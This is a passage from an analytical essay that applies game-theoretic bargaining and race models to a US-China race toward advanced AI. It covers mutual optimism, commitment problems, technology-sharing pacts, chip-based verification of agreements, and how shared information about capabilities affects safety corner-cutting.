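Lindsey takes this as support for the theory that mutual optimism causes conflict. It fits poorly with Fey and Ramsay's reasoning, which implies that each admiral should have treated the other's willingness to fight as a warning. But some admirals may have fought because of orders or to protect a convoy, and Fey and Ramsay's proof excludes such motives. If rival governments behave like Lindsey's admirals, both will account for public test scores and chip counts, and any remaining overconfidence will concern what those figures leave out.

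### Slantchev and Tarar's reply

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reject Fey and Ramsay's premise that either side can impose a settlement. In one of their examples, both states are fully informed. War is worth 0.25 to each, while the settlement gives one state 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second state would rather fight, but Fey and Ramsay's rules produce peace anyway because they let the first state impose the settlement.

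Slantchev and Tarar think it is better to model a state making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a dissatisfied rival without knowing how strong that rival is. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong rival would win a war 75 percent of the time and a weak one 25 percent, and that fighting would lose each side the equivalent of a tenth of the prize. A strong rival will then accept no less than 65 percent of the prize, while a weak one will accept 15 percent. Offering 65 percent guarantees peace but gives a weak rival more than it would have settled for. The state does better on average by offering 15 percent as long as it thinks its rival is less than about 71 percent likely to be strong. If the rival is strong, it refuses that offer and they fight.

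Both states reasoned correctly in this example. One was optimistic enough to risk a low offer, which the other was strong enough to reject. Slantchev and Tarar call this outcome war through mutual optimism.

That description is debatable. A state that thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to be strong gives itself a 40 percent chance of winning and expects 0.30 from a war. The strong rival expects 0.65. Both would prefer any split that gave the rival between 0.65 and 0.70 to fighting. The state still makes the low offer, because the gamble is worth 0.36 to it on average and the safe offer is worth 0.35. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, object that Slantchev and Tarar define this state's optimism by whether its offer will be accepted, when it should depend on how the state would do in a war. I think the objection is fair, but the example still matters for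 AI because it shows that talks can fail when one government demands too much, even if there is a deal that both would have taken.

The first state should at least learn from the refusal that its rival is stronger than it had hoped, but it may still underestimate the rival. Slantchev and Tarar show that when the rival could also be of middling strength, a state that had the chance to make a second offer might reasonably make one that is still too low for a strong rival. An American government whose terms China rejected could likewise raise its estimate of Chinese AI and still underestimate it.

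### Racing needs no consent

Fey and Ramsay also examine what happens when either side can start a war alone. One optimistic state is then enough to create some risk of war. In these models, whenever war is possible, it also happens in some cases where the two sides are not both optimistic. Fey and Ramsay compare this to an office shared by two graduate students. If the light is on, both students may be in, but either could have switched it on alone, so the presence of both students does not explain why the light is on.

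An AI race is closer to this case than to the dice game. Either government can train a bigger model on its own, but a mutual pause requires both to agree, so one overconfident state can keep the race going even if its rival has judged the odds correctly. The race also continues during negotiations, so a state that thinks it will probably win loses little by letting them drag on.

The need for consent also changes what each side should learn from the other. In the original dice game, Bob's willingness to play is bad news for Alice. Suppose instead that the contest goes ahead if *either* player wants it, and Alice rolls a 3. If Bob has a 4 or more, he will insist on playing whatever she does. Her choice matters only if he has a 3 or less, and a 3 never loses to those numbers, so she should insist too. Once both players insist with a 3, the same argument applies to a 2. In the end, only a player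 with a 1 holds back, and the contest takes place 35 times out of 36.

This is a small version of what Fey and Ramsay call strategic inference, which can lead even pessimistic leaders to start wars. In an AI race, it would make an offer to pause look like an admission of weakness. If Beijing proposed a halt, officials in Washington might conclude that China's programme was going badly and become keener to continue. They would have less reason to think so if they believed Beijing feared a disaster.

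A higher fee also weakens the effect. If each dice player had to pay 0.7 to play instead of a very small fee, only a 6 would look good enough at first. The same chain of reasoning would then stop at 4, and the players would avoid the contest a quarter of the time. In an AI race, the danger of disaster discourages a contest as the fee does, provided that both governments believe the danger is real.

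The premises about knowledge are doubtful for AI as well. A war is obvious to both sides, but a state can train a model in secret, and its rival may not know there is a race. The assumption of a common prior is even harder to defend. Admirals could study centuries of earlier battles, but nobody has ever run a race to superintelligence. Officials on the two sides can disagree about whether such a system is possible, or which research will lead to it, even when neither has secret information that would settle the question. If Washington thinks Beijing's confidence comes from a mistaken theory, that confidence gives Washington no reason to lower its own.

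Fey and Ramsay's first result shows that both sides' confidence in winning would not lead rational rivals with the same prior beliefs into a contest that either could veto. This offers little reassurance about an AI race, because the states in it have no such veto and may not share prior beliefs.

### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing about which ones matter

Two governments can agree on every measurement and still both believe they are ahead, if each judges the race by the measure on which it does well.

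Suppose both governments agree that the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning if the best models decide the race, and that China has an 80 percent chance if industrial use decides it. American officials are 90 percent sure that models will be decisive, while Chinese officials are 90 percent sure that industrial use will be. Each state then gives itself a 74 percent chance of winning, for a total of 148 percent. With a 20 percent chance of disaster, under the bargaining formula, no deal would be acceptable to both.

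The two rivals disagree about what AI will turn out to be good for, which they can only learn with time. Better intelligence gathering would not resolve this disagreement, because they already agree about everything it could measure.

Two rivals can both believe they are ahead without deceiving themselves. A country that expects industrial use of AI to matter most will invest in it and become good at it, so its strengths can follow from its beliefs. But officials may also come to think that whatever their country already does well is what counts. It is hard to tell from outside whether the belief or the strength came first.

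### Ordinary overconfidence

Most healthy people overrate their abilities, their control over events and their safety from harm. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, which uses a computer simulation to argue that overconfidence can be an advantage in war, calls these "positive illusions" a standard finding in psychology and says that groups, organisations and states, if anything, exaggerate them further. A state that overrates its safety will demand more, as will one that overrates its strength.

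*Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, describes an experiment in which volunteers played a computer game, each leading a fictional country in a dispute with another player's. Before starting, they predicted how they would rank among all the participants. On average their predictions were too optimistic, since they could not all finish near the top. The more overconfident players were more likely to attack, and men were more likely than women to be overconfident and to attack.

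The experiment shows that overconfidence and aggression are correlated, but not that overconfidence causes aggression. Aggressive people might be more inclined to predict success. The volunteers also had no intelligence services to inform them and no colleagues to challenge them, and their mistakes did not cost lives. Advisers in real governments could correct a leader's illusions, though advisers who want to keep their jobs may reinforce them.

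Overconfidence can also keep a leader from learning from the evidence. Slantchev and Tarar describe a leader who is convinced of his own superiority and thinks his opponent is incapable of seeing it. He learns nothing from her willingness to fight, because he already thought she was deluded. She may think the same of him. Both could follow Alice's reasoning about the dice, but neither would accept that the other player had looked at the die properly.

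### Who gains from saying that the country is ahead or behind

Leaders rely on other people to tell them how the race is going, some of whom gain by slanting what they report. An official who championed export controls will be reluctant to report that the controls failed. The head of a national AI programme wants it to look successful. Incentives like these can make leaders in both countries optimistic at the same time.

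Other incentives produce pessimism. A company that wants subsidies or lighter regulation has reason to warn that the rival country is close behind. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI told the White House that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking. In the same submission, it asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI may have been right about the race, but it had reason to say so either way. A company that tells officials the country could lose may still want to tell investors that its own models are the best in the world.

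A warning that a country is losing the AI race makes an agreement easier only if its officials also think the rival would agree to stop. If American officials lower their estimated chance of winning from 70 to 50 percent, an equal deal that they would have refused becomes acceptable. But companies that promote the fear of falling behind usually recommend going faster, and they tend to present the rival as determined to win, which suggests that it would refuse a deal or break one. Officials who accept the whole story may become less confident of victory and even less interested in talks.

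### When a trailing state expects no fair offer

A mistaken second-order belief can also keep a trailing state from opening talks. In the earlier example, both states give the leader a 70 percent chance of winning. With the danger at 20 percent, the leader would accept as little as 0.56 of the prize and the follower as little as 0.24. But if the follower wrongly thinks the leader is certain of victory, it will expect the leader to insist on at least 0.80. That would leave the follower no more than 0.20, less than the 0.24 it expects from racing. The follower therefore sees no point in opening talks, although the leader would have made an acceptable offer.

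In Slantchev and Tarar's model, a state that thinks its rival is weak makes low offers, so the follower has some grounds for its suspicion. If the leader has been boasting to impress voters or investors, the follower may assume the leader believes its own boasts. The leader could privately admit that it is less sure than it sounds, but that would weaken its bargaining position.

The follower could instead try to make the leader less confident. Slantchev and Tarar note that states often do this through actions that raise the risk of war, because a rival would not believe a signal that was easy to send. In AI, the obvious signal is a much better model. Building one might persuade the leader to offer fairer terms, but the follower would have to race to build it, and the leader might speed up in response.

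## Why a state that believes it is behind may still refuse a deal

A government that thinks it is losing a race may refuse a deal because it can try to catch up instead, and it may suspect that the deal would stop it from doing so. Under the bargaining formula alone, such a state should be easy to satisfy. If the danger of disaster is 20 percent, a follower with a 30 percent chance of winning would take any share of the prize above 24 percent, so two rivals who both think they are the follower should find a deal easily.

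### Two effects of feeling behind

A state that believes it is behind expects less reward from racing, which favours a deal, but it may also feel more urgency to catch up, which favours effort and risk-taking. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) describes both reactions. An actor that learns it is far behind may leave the prize to its opponent, while one that overestimates its opponent may put too much into capability and too little into safety. False American fears of a Soviet missile lead around 1960, for instance, encouraged a build-up.

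A state that is behind expects less from a race than the leader does because it is less likely to win. But it can gain more from extra effort, because that effort raises its chance of winning by more. In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, racing while the rival pauses raises a follower's chance from 30 to 66 percent, but a leader's only from 70 to about 91 percent.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for the second effect. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and more money right away, but it added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants chose it more often when they had fallen behind and less often when they were ahead. They also chose it more often after their opponent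 had done so. These patterns come from an exploratory analysis and need confirmation. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could ruin both sides.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models states that race even though they expect to end up worse off. Each state compares going first with letting its rival go first. Suppose going first is worth −1, because of the risk of ruin, and coming second is worth −3. Both states then try to go first, although both would be better off if neither did. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged. This is a good objection to a promise that nobody checks, but inspections could change the payoffs, since a state that broke the pause could no longer count on going first.

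### What a freeze leaves the follower

Whether a follower gains from stopping depends on what happens afterwards. If a temporary pause keeps the gap constant and makes the later contest safe, the follower still has a 30 percent chance of winning. The pause is then worth 0.30 to the follower, compared with 0.24 from racing now, so it should accept.

A permanent limit takes that chance away. Suppose the leader's better systems bring it 80 percent of the benefits for as long as the limit lasts. The follower gets 0.20, less than the 0.24 it expects from racing, and refuses. The leader would get 0.80 under the limit but only 0.56 from racing, so it could compensate the follower. Any transfer worth between 0.04 and 0.24 would leave both better off than racing. The follower's refusal therefore shows only that it rejects a limit without compensation.

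Countries without nuclear weapons made a similar objection in the 1960s, as Stafford and Trager recount in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Many other countries protested that it would permanently divide the world into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". This history makes Beijing's suspicion of American proposals to restrain AI easier to understand. Ending export controls, as Chinese diplomats sought at Geneva in 2024, could have served as compensation.

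A follower that thinks it is closing the gap may also refuse because it could get better terms later. If its chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the least it would accept rises from 0.24 to 0.40, and the most it could get rises from 0.44 to 0.60. The follower has to weigh this gain against the risk that the leader wins or causes a disaster while it waits.

Two states that both believe they are behind may both reject a permanent freeze, because each thinks it would lock in the other's lead. Their pessimism would help them agree on how to divide the prize, but it makes them less willing to leave things as they are.

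### Why the leader fears giving its rival time

The leader has the opposite worry, that the follower will catch up during a pause and then demand new terms. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that the more ambitious global agreements are unlikely.

Suppose A has a 70 percent chance of winning if the race continues now. Both states know that B would catch up during a pause and that the danger of a race is 20 percent.

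| | A's chance of winning | A's race payoff | B's race payoff | Share A could get in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| After B catches up | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

Today, both would gain from a deal that gave A 0.66 of the prize and B 0.34. After catching up, however, B could get 0.40 by racing, so it could threaten to resume the race unless A offered it more than 0.34. If they then evenly split the gains from avoiding a race, each would get 0.50. A can foresee this, and racing now is worth 0.56 to it, so it refuses the deal.

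Both states know every number in the table, and each knows that the other does. B may be sincere when it promises to respect A's larger share, but A has no reason to think B will keep the promise once B is stronger. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able and willing to break or reopen it. Fearon treated commitment problems and private information as separate causes of war, and accurate beliefs about who leads do not remove the commitment problem. Because B cannot bind itself, it ends up with 0.24 when it could have had at least 0.34.

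Several changes could lead A to accept the deal. If both states put the danger above about 29 percent, A would expect less than 0.50 from racing and would accept even though it foresaw the new terms. A would also accept a 0.66 share if at least a little over a third of the deal's total value arrived before B reopened the deal. B could instead give A something worth between 0.06 and 0.26 in advance, but A might take it and race anyway.

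The two states could also design the pause to keep the gap from closing. That would remove A's fear, but if the pause became permanent, B would face the freeze it had reason to refuse.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that states have fought preventive wars because they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. According to the paper, the United States or China would probably not attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that many officials still regard as science fiction. A leading state that fears a rival catching up can respond less drastically by continuing to race.

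Two states that both believe they are behind do not have this fear, since each expects to be the one catching up. A temporary pause may therefore appeal to both. But each may also plan to use the pause to close the gap, perhaps in secret, which could make the agreement hard to keep.

### When a follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, examines when a trailing state will use a dangerous technology before understanding it. In the model, the leader starts at the second of three levels of knowledge and the follower at the first. In each round, both can use the technology or wait, and each has some chance of moving up a level. A more powerful version of the technology is more likely to win the race, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster unless the state has learned enough to use it safely. A state that reaches the third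 level can use the technology without risk.

Winning is worth 0 and disaster is worth −1 to both states. Losing is worth −η, where η is between 0 and 1, so disaster is always worse than losing. η measures the enmity between the states, meaning how much worse off a state is when its rival succeeds safely instead of it. Each state can see the other's level of knowledge, so the results do not depend on either one misjudging the gap.

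A simplified version of the follower's choice helps to explain the results. Suppose the follower will certainly lose if it waits. If it gambles, it has a chance *w* of winning and a chance *r* of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses as before. Gambling is better if

η > r / (w + r).

A follower gambles only if it strongly fears losing and has a reasonable chance of winning. With a 20 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster, it gambles if losing is more than a third as bad as disaster. If its technology is so poor that it has only a 2 percent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, it gambles only if losing is at least 83 percent as bad as disaster.

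The full model is more complicated because the leader can act too and the follower might catch up. But the simplified rule gives a fairly similar result in one of the paper's examples, where enmity is 0.3 and an attempt by the follower has a 50 percent chance of ending the race, through either victory or disaster. The rule implies that the follower gambles if the risk of disaster is below 15 percent, while in the full model it always gambles below about 17 percent.

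Whether a close race is safer depends on the same two conditions. The follower waits if enmity is moderate or if it is not very capable. The danger rises if it then catches up, because both states may use the technology. If enmity is high and the follower is capable, it risks using the technology while it is behind. Catching up can make the race safer in that case, because the follower can achieve the same performance with a technology it understands better. In another example, catching up reduces the follower's risk of disaster from 11 percent per attempt to 1 percent. At the lowest levels of enmity, neither state uses the technology until it is safe.

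Stafford and colleagues compare the follower to a runner in a race. A runner who is hopelessly far back gives up, and one who is level with the leader has a fair chance without cheating. The most dangerous runner is slightly behind, close enough to win but only by cutting a corner. They expect that Britain would not cut corners on safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might. A reckless follower can also make the leader more reckless, because the leader may hurry to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

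This model does not include negotiations between the two governments, so it cannot show directly whether a follower would refuse a treaty. A follower that greatly fears losing would gain much from an agreement that protected it from domination. A freeze that left its rival in control would avert the disaster but might still bring much of the loss the follower fears. A follower with high enmity toward its rival therefore has reason to refuse some deals and to want others strongly.

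Some officials may think losing to a rival is almost as bad as disaster. *Triple Risk* quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." They warn that officials who think this way might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

By the simplified rule, officials could behave this way without holding extreme views. If gambling gave them a 30 percent chance of winning, they would accept a 10 percent risk of disaster as long as losing was more than a quarter as bad as disaster. If losing was half as bad, they would accept a risk of almost 30 percent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe what officials might do, but they give no example in the passage of a government that has knowingly made this choice about AI. A government that dismissed the danger as science fiction could also take the risk without deciding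 it was worth taking.

### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, also a preliminary paper, proposes a way to compensate the follower. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs. In the model, the follower stops its own research, and the leader shares one of its older discoveries each time it makes a new one. The gap stays the same, and the leader is sure to be first to "transformative AI", the breakthrough that ends the race. The follower gives up the chance to be first but receives a growing supply of useful technology without doing the research. Both also benefit because only one of them risks accidents. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

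When ordinary advances in AI are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up even without a pact. When they are worth more, it may keep researching however far behind it is. The leader will then agree to share its discoveries only if the follower is close enough to threaten its victory, and the follower will agree to stop researching in return only if it is not too close. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". In their main example, the pact holds when the gap is two discoveries. The follower would rather try to overtake if the gap is one, and the leader would rather keep its discoveries if the gap is three or more.

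In that example, losing the race harms a state four times as much as winning benefits it. If that harm is cut to a quarter of its size, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader no longer has enough to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of agreement easier, because the leader then has a reason to give something up for certainty.

In the model, both states know the size of the gap, but the same example suggests what would happen if they misjudged it. Suppose the true gap is two, but the leader thinks it is three and the follower thinks it is one. Neither would want to keep the pact. If instead the leader thought the gap was one and the follower thought it was three, both would want to keep it. This supports the claim that rivals cooperate more easily when each rates its own position lower, at least if sharing does not reveal the mistake.

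If the leader paid the follower not to do research, the leader would pull further ahead until the follower was no longer a threat and the payments could stop. The follower can foresee this and may start racing before it happens. The leader can foresee that in turn, so the deal may collapse before it begins. Sharing technology avoids this commitment problem because the follower stays close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. Payments still work better in some versions of the model, especially when discoveries come slowly.

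Many states without nuclear weapons found the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty acceptable after negotiators guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the bargain they describe. Several countries were close enough to building a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough away to value help with nuclear energy. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about forty could build them.

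The case is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. Some countries had nuclear-armed allies to protect them, and one historian whom Stafford and Trager cite denies that the United States had committed to such a trade when it ratified the treaty. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. An AI version of the trade would raise the same worry, since knowledge useful in industry may also help the follower build the systems it has promised not to build. The United States would also have to share technology with the country that its export controls are meant to keep from getting it.

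### How quickly cheating comes to light

Each side also has to worry that the other will race in secret. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes security processors attached to AI chips. These processors would let a state prove what work its chips had done, or would block forbidden work.

Their model gives each state a payoff of 1 if both keep an agreement. A state that wins the race gets *U*, and one that loses, or suffers a disaster, gets 0. When one state notices the other cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and they race. Cheating does not pay as long as

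U × (1 − chance of disaster) × (chance of winning after cheating first) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the deal, and that the chance of disaster might be 10 percent. Cheating is then unattractive unless it gives a state a better than 74 percent chance of winning. If inspectors notice the cheating within weeks, the state gains only a small head start and its chance of winning stays close to 50 percent, so cheating is worth about 0.68 times as much as keeping the deal. If the state can hide its cheating until its chance reaches 90 percent, cheating is worth about 1.22 times as much.

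These results depend heavily on how much a government wants to win. If victory is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls from 74 to 56 percent, and detection has to be much faster. A greater fear of disaster has the opposite effect. With victory worth 1.5, a chance of disaster above one in three would make cheating unattractive even to a state that was sure to win if no disaster happened. (The paper gives a different cut-off, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

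The model assumes that the agreement treats both sides equally. A follower whose share was worth only 0.4 would have much less to lose by cheating. With the same values for victory and disaster, it would gain by cheating if that gave it more than a 30 percent chance of winning. An agreement that keeps a follower behind therefore needs faster detection of cheating than one that treats it as an equal.

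Aarne and Petrie also consider whether an unequal pair would sign an agreement. With their example values, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the agreement, so it would stay out, although they think such a leader might still join. The leader would join if the chance of disaster were above about 17 percent, or if the follower offered concessions. The follower expects only 0.27 from racing, so it could concede a lot and still be better off with the agreement.

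Violations are harder to detect when developers can keep their best systems to themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to slow down but can hide new capabilities until they release a product. The longer the delay before release, the larger the lead a company can build before its rivals respond, and the stronger its temptation to break the agreement. Governments would face a similar temptation if they could use powerful models in secret.

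Chips that block forbidden work could make successful cheating more rewarding, because a state that got around the controls would be racing against a rival whose chips were still restricted. Chips that only report violations would let the rival respond quickly, but they would leave both sides with large stocks of unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race. Inspectors could help with either arrangement, and rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. *Who Can Say No?* points out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

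None of this prevents a follower from catching up openly and then asking for better terms. Monitoring can also become inadequate as a pause goes on. In Gan's example, inspectors who take nine months to find a secret project would find it in time at the start of a pause, but not two years later, when a cheating follower could catch up in less than six months.

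## What happens when each side learns the other's true position

Inspectors who search for a secret project will also learn how far the other state has progressed. Under the bargaining formula this should help, because two governments that each give themselves a 70 percent chance of winning cannot both keep believing this once they share the same evidence. But a state can also use what it learns to race harder, and in some models accurate knowledge of a rival makes disaster more likely.

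### Why knowledge can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

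A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival wins safely. As in the model of the gambling follower, η is enmity, so at η = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | η = 1, μ = 2 | η = 0.5, μ = 2 | η = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 50% |
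| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows nobody's capability has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety a little would make it slightly more likely to win, but would also add danger to the half of races it would have won anyway. When μ is 2, the higher chance of winning is not worth the added danger.

When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team expects to lose unless it cuts corners on safety, while a strong one can take precautions without expecting to lose. In the first column, each team's safety level is half its capability, so disaster is most likely when both teams are weak.

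If both teams' capabilities are public, even strong teams cut corners when they are nearly equal. Each can see that dropping a few precautions would put it ahead, and that its rival could do the same. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true information does harm when people learn it.

The last column shows that secrecy is not always safer, even in this model. When μ is only 0.5, capability matters much less than willingness to cut corners, and teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own.

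Complete ignorance, where neither side knows even its own position, is the safest case in every column. It is more plausible than it sounds, because AI developers may know what staff and computers they have without knowing how hard the problem is. But a government cannot forget what it has learned about its own laboratories, so the useful comparison for inspections is between knowing only one's own position and knowing both.

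### How luck changes the result

The team with the higher score always wins in that model. In the paper on technology races that Trager wrote with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park, luck matters too. Two states each have a capability *x* and choose a safety level *s*, and a state's performance is k = x − s. Its chance of winning against a rival *j* is

Pr(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)).

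The number *m* measures the decisiveness of the race, which is how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that performs better by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 88 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Decisiveness is low when researchers have to search through many ideas before one works, and high when they know what to do and mainly need to do it faster. Trager and his co-authors illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important work on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. It then spent heavily and went ahead with the first test even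 though some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere. But the country had also entered the war by then, which could explain the hurry without any change in decisiveness.

The effect of *m* is easiest to calculate for two states that know they are exactly level. Reducing safety improves a state's chance of winning but makes its technology less likely to work, so each state chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1. With η at 0.9, both take full precautions as long as *m* is below about 2.2, but the chance of disaster is 63 percent when *m* is 6 and 89 percent when it is 20.

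Trager and his co-authors compare the same three states of knowledge as Armstrong and colleagues, and find that knowing nobody's capability is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on *m*. In the case they plot (μ = 1.44, η = 0.9), public information is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

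As luck matters more, public information becomes safer, because close rivals no longer gain much from cutting corners and quickly restore their precautions. With private information, most of the danger comes from weak states that assume they are behind. These states respond less to a fall in *m* because they still expect to lose unless they take risks. Publishing both capabilities would show some of them that they are too far behind for corner-cutting to help, and others that their rival is weak too.

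The figure of 6 belongs to that one plotted case, and even there the two scenarios end up almost equally dangerous if *m* is high enough. When the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the chance of disaster at 49.5 percent in both, against 20 percent when neither state knows anyone's capability. If μ is 2 instead of 1.44, private information gives 30 percent and public information 38. (Trager and his co-authors print a condition under which public information would be more dangerous in this limit only if μ were above 2.84, but the formulas put the dividing line at about 1.44.)

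Nobody has measured *m* for AI. The race may be quite decisive if more computing power reliably produces better models, but it may not be if superintelligence requires an idea that nobody has had yet. Roussel and colleagues use the same contest formula in their moratorium model. Their main case corresponds to an *m* of 10, and a more uncertain case to 5. Their conjecture that doubt about the gap would make a pause easier to sustain relies on Armstrong and colleagues, so it may be less reliable in a race where luck plays a large part.

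Trager and his co-authors suggest that a state might also cut corners because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive, even if it does not think so itself. American officials who thought the next breakthrough was mostly luck might still hurry if they expected Beijing to gamble on a small advantage. Exchanging test results would not correct this, because the results do not show how much either government values a small lead.

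The analysis so far assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in AI the loser's experiments could go wrong too. Trager and his co-authors find that this makes states more careless, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If both states contribute equally to the danger, the 20 percent figure above rises to 56 percent.

### When both states know the gap

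If both states know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ, and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/η. The laggard's safety is (1 − η) times the leader's.

The leader is as careful as it can be without tempting the laggard to overtake. If the leader's safety is *s*, the laggard has to reduce its own to just below *s* − Δ to get in front. It would then win and succeed with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, whereas it gets (1 − η)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* exceeds Δ/η, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/η.

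With η at 0.9, this gives:

| Known gap Δ | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% |

The laggard takes fewer precautions than the leader at every gap, but its precautions do not affect the chance of disaster because the leader always wins. Once the leader's advantage reaches 0.9, it can take full precautions and still win. If the states are exactly level, both take no precautions and disaster is certain.

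This last result is too extreme to take literally because it requires a race without any luck between states that consider losing nine-tenths as bad as disaster. A government that considered losing only a tenth as bad as disaster would have an η of 0.1. If it led by a gap of 0.09, it would take 90 percent of the possible precautions instead of 10 percent, and two such states that were level would take all of them unless *m* was above 20. Officials who seriously feared extinction would probably have an η closer to 0.1, so knowing that they were level would do much less harm.

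Known parity is not the worst case in every model. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a capable follower with high enmity can become safer as it catches up. In the models discussed here, a state's capability stays fixed while it decides how careful to be, so no state learns to be safer over time.

### Four historical races

Trager and his co-authors sort four historical cases by what the states knew and how far apart they were. "Risk" here means how much risk the trailing state took compared with the other cases.

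| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: race for intercontinental missiles |
| Public information | High risk: Space Race | Low risk: Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The Space Race fits the theory best. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, which showed the United States that its rival was ahead. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but now made it urgent. An American launch failed that December, and an American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. The Space Race is weak evidence about shared disasters, though, because a failed American launch did not endanger the Soviet Union. According to a note in the paper, the Space Race was also probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

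In the missile case, the United States hurried because it wrongly thought it was behind. It built a very large number of missiles, which was dangerous in a different way from doing too little to make a new technology safe.

South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990. The paper argues that secrecy prevented a race with rivals who might otherwise have responded. But this hardly seems to be a case of a small gap with a capable leader, since the United States and the Soviet Union were decades ahead. Some of South Africa's neighbours may also have had no realistic way to respond even if they had known about the weapons.

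In discussing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Trager and his co-authors say that countries such as Argentina and Brazil held back because they knew a race would be futile. They also mention that countries received civilian technology in exchange for their restraint and risked international retaliation if they broke the treaty. The model includes neither incentive. Because states in the low-risk case with public information had also signed an agreement, the case cannot show what information would have done alone.

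The table mainly illustrates the argument, because each cell has only one example, chosen by people who already had the theory. Testing the theory would require many more races and a measure of risk that does not depend on knowing how each race turned out.

### Adding the option of a deal

States in both models choose their safety levels separately and cannot sign an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might agree to avoid a race to the bottom, and Trager and colleagues leave agreements to future research. The models therefore show how information affects a race that is going to happen, not how it affects a negotiation.

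Neither paper calculates what a deal between the two states would be worth, but it can be inferred from the formulas. Suppose the states can agree to develop the technology with full precautions and give each an even chance of coming first. Each state would get 1 half the time and 1 − η the other half, so the deal is worth 1 − η/2 to each, or 0.55 when η is 0.9.

In a race with a known gap, the leader wins and succeeds with probability Δ/η, which is therefore its race payoff. The leader prefers the equal deal as long as

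Δ/η ≤ 1 − η/2.

With η at 0.9, the leader accepts the agreement only if the gap is at most 0.495. It gains a great deal by signing at a gap of 0.09, where it expects only 0.10 from racing, but barely gains at 0.45, where it expects 0.50. The laggard never expects more than 0.10 from racing, so it accepts at any gap.

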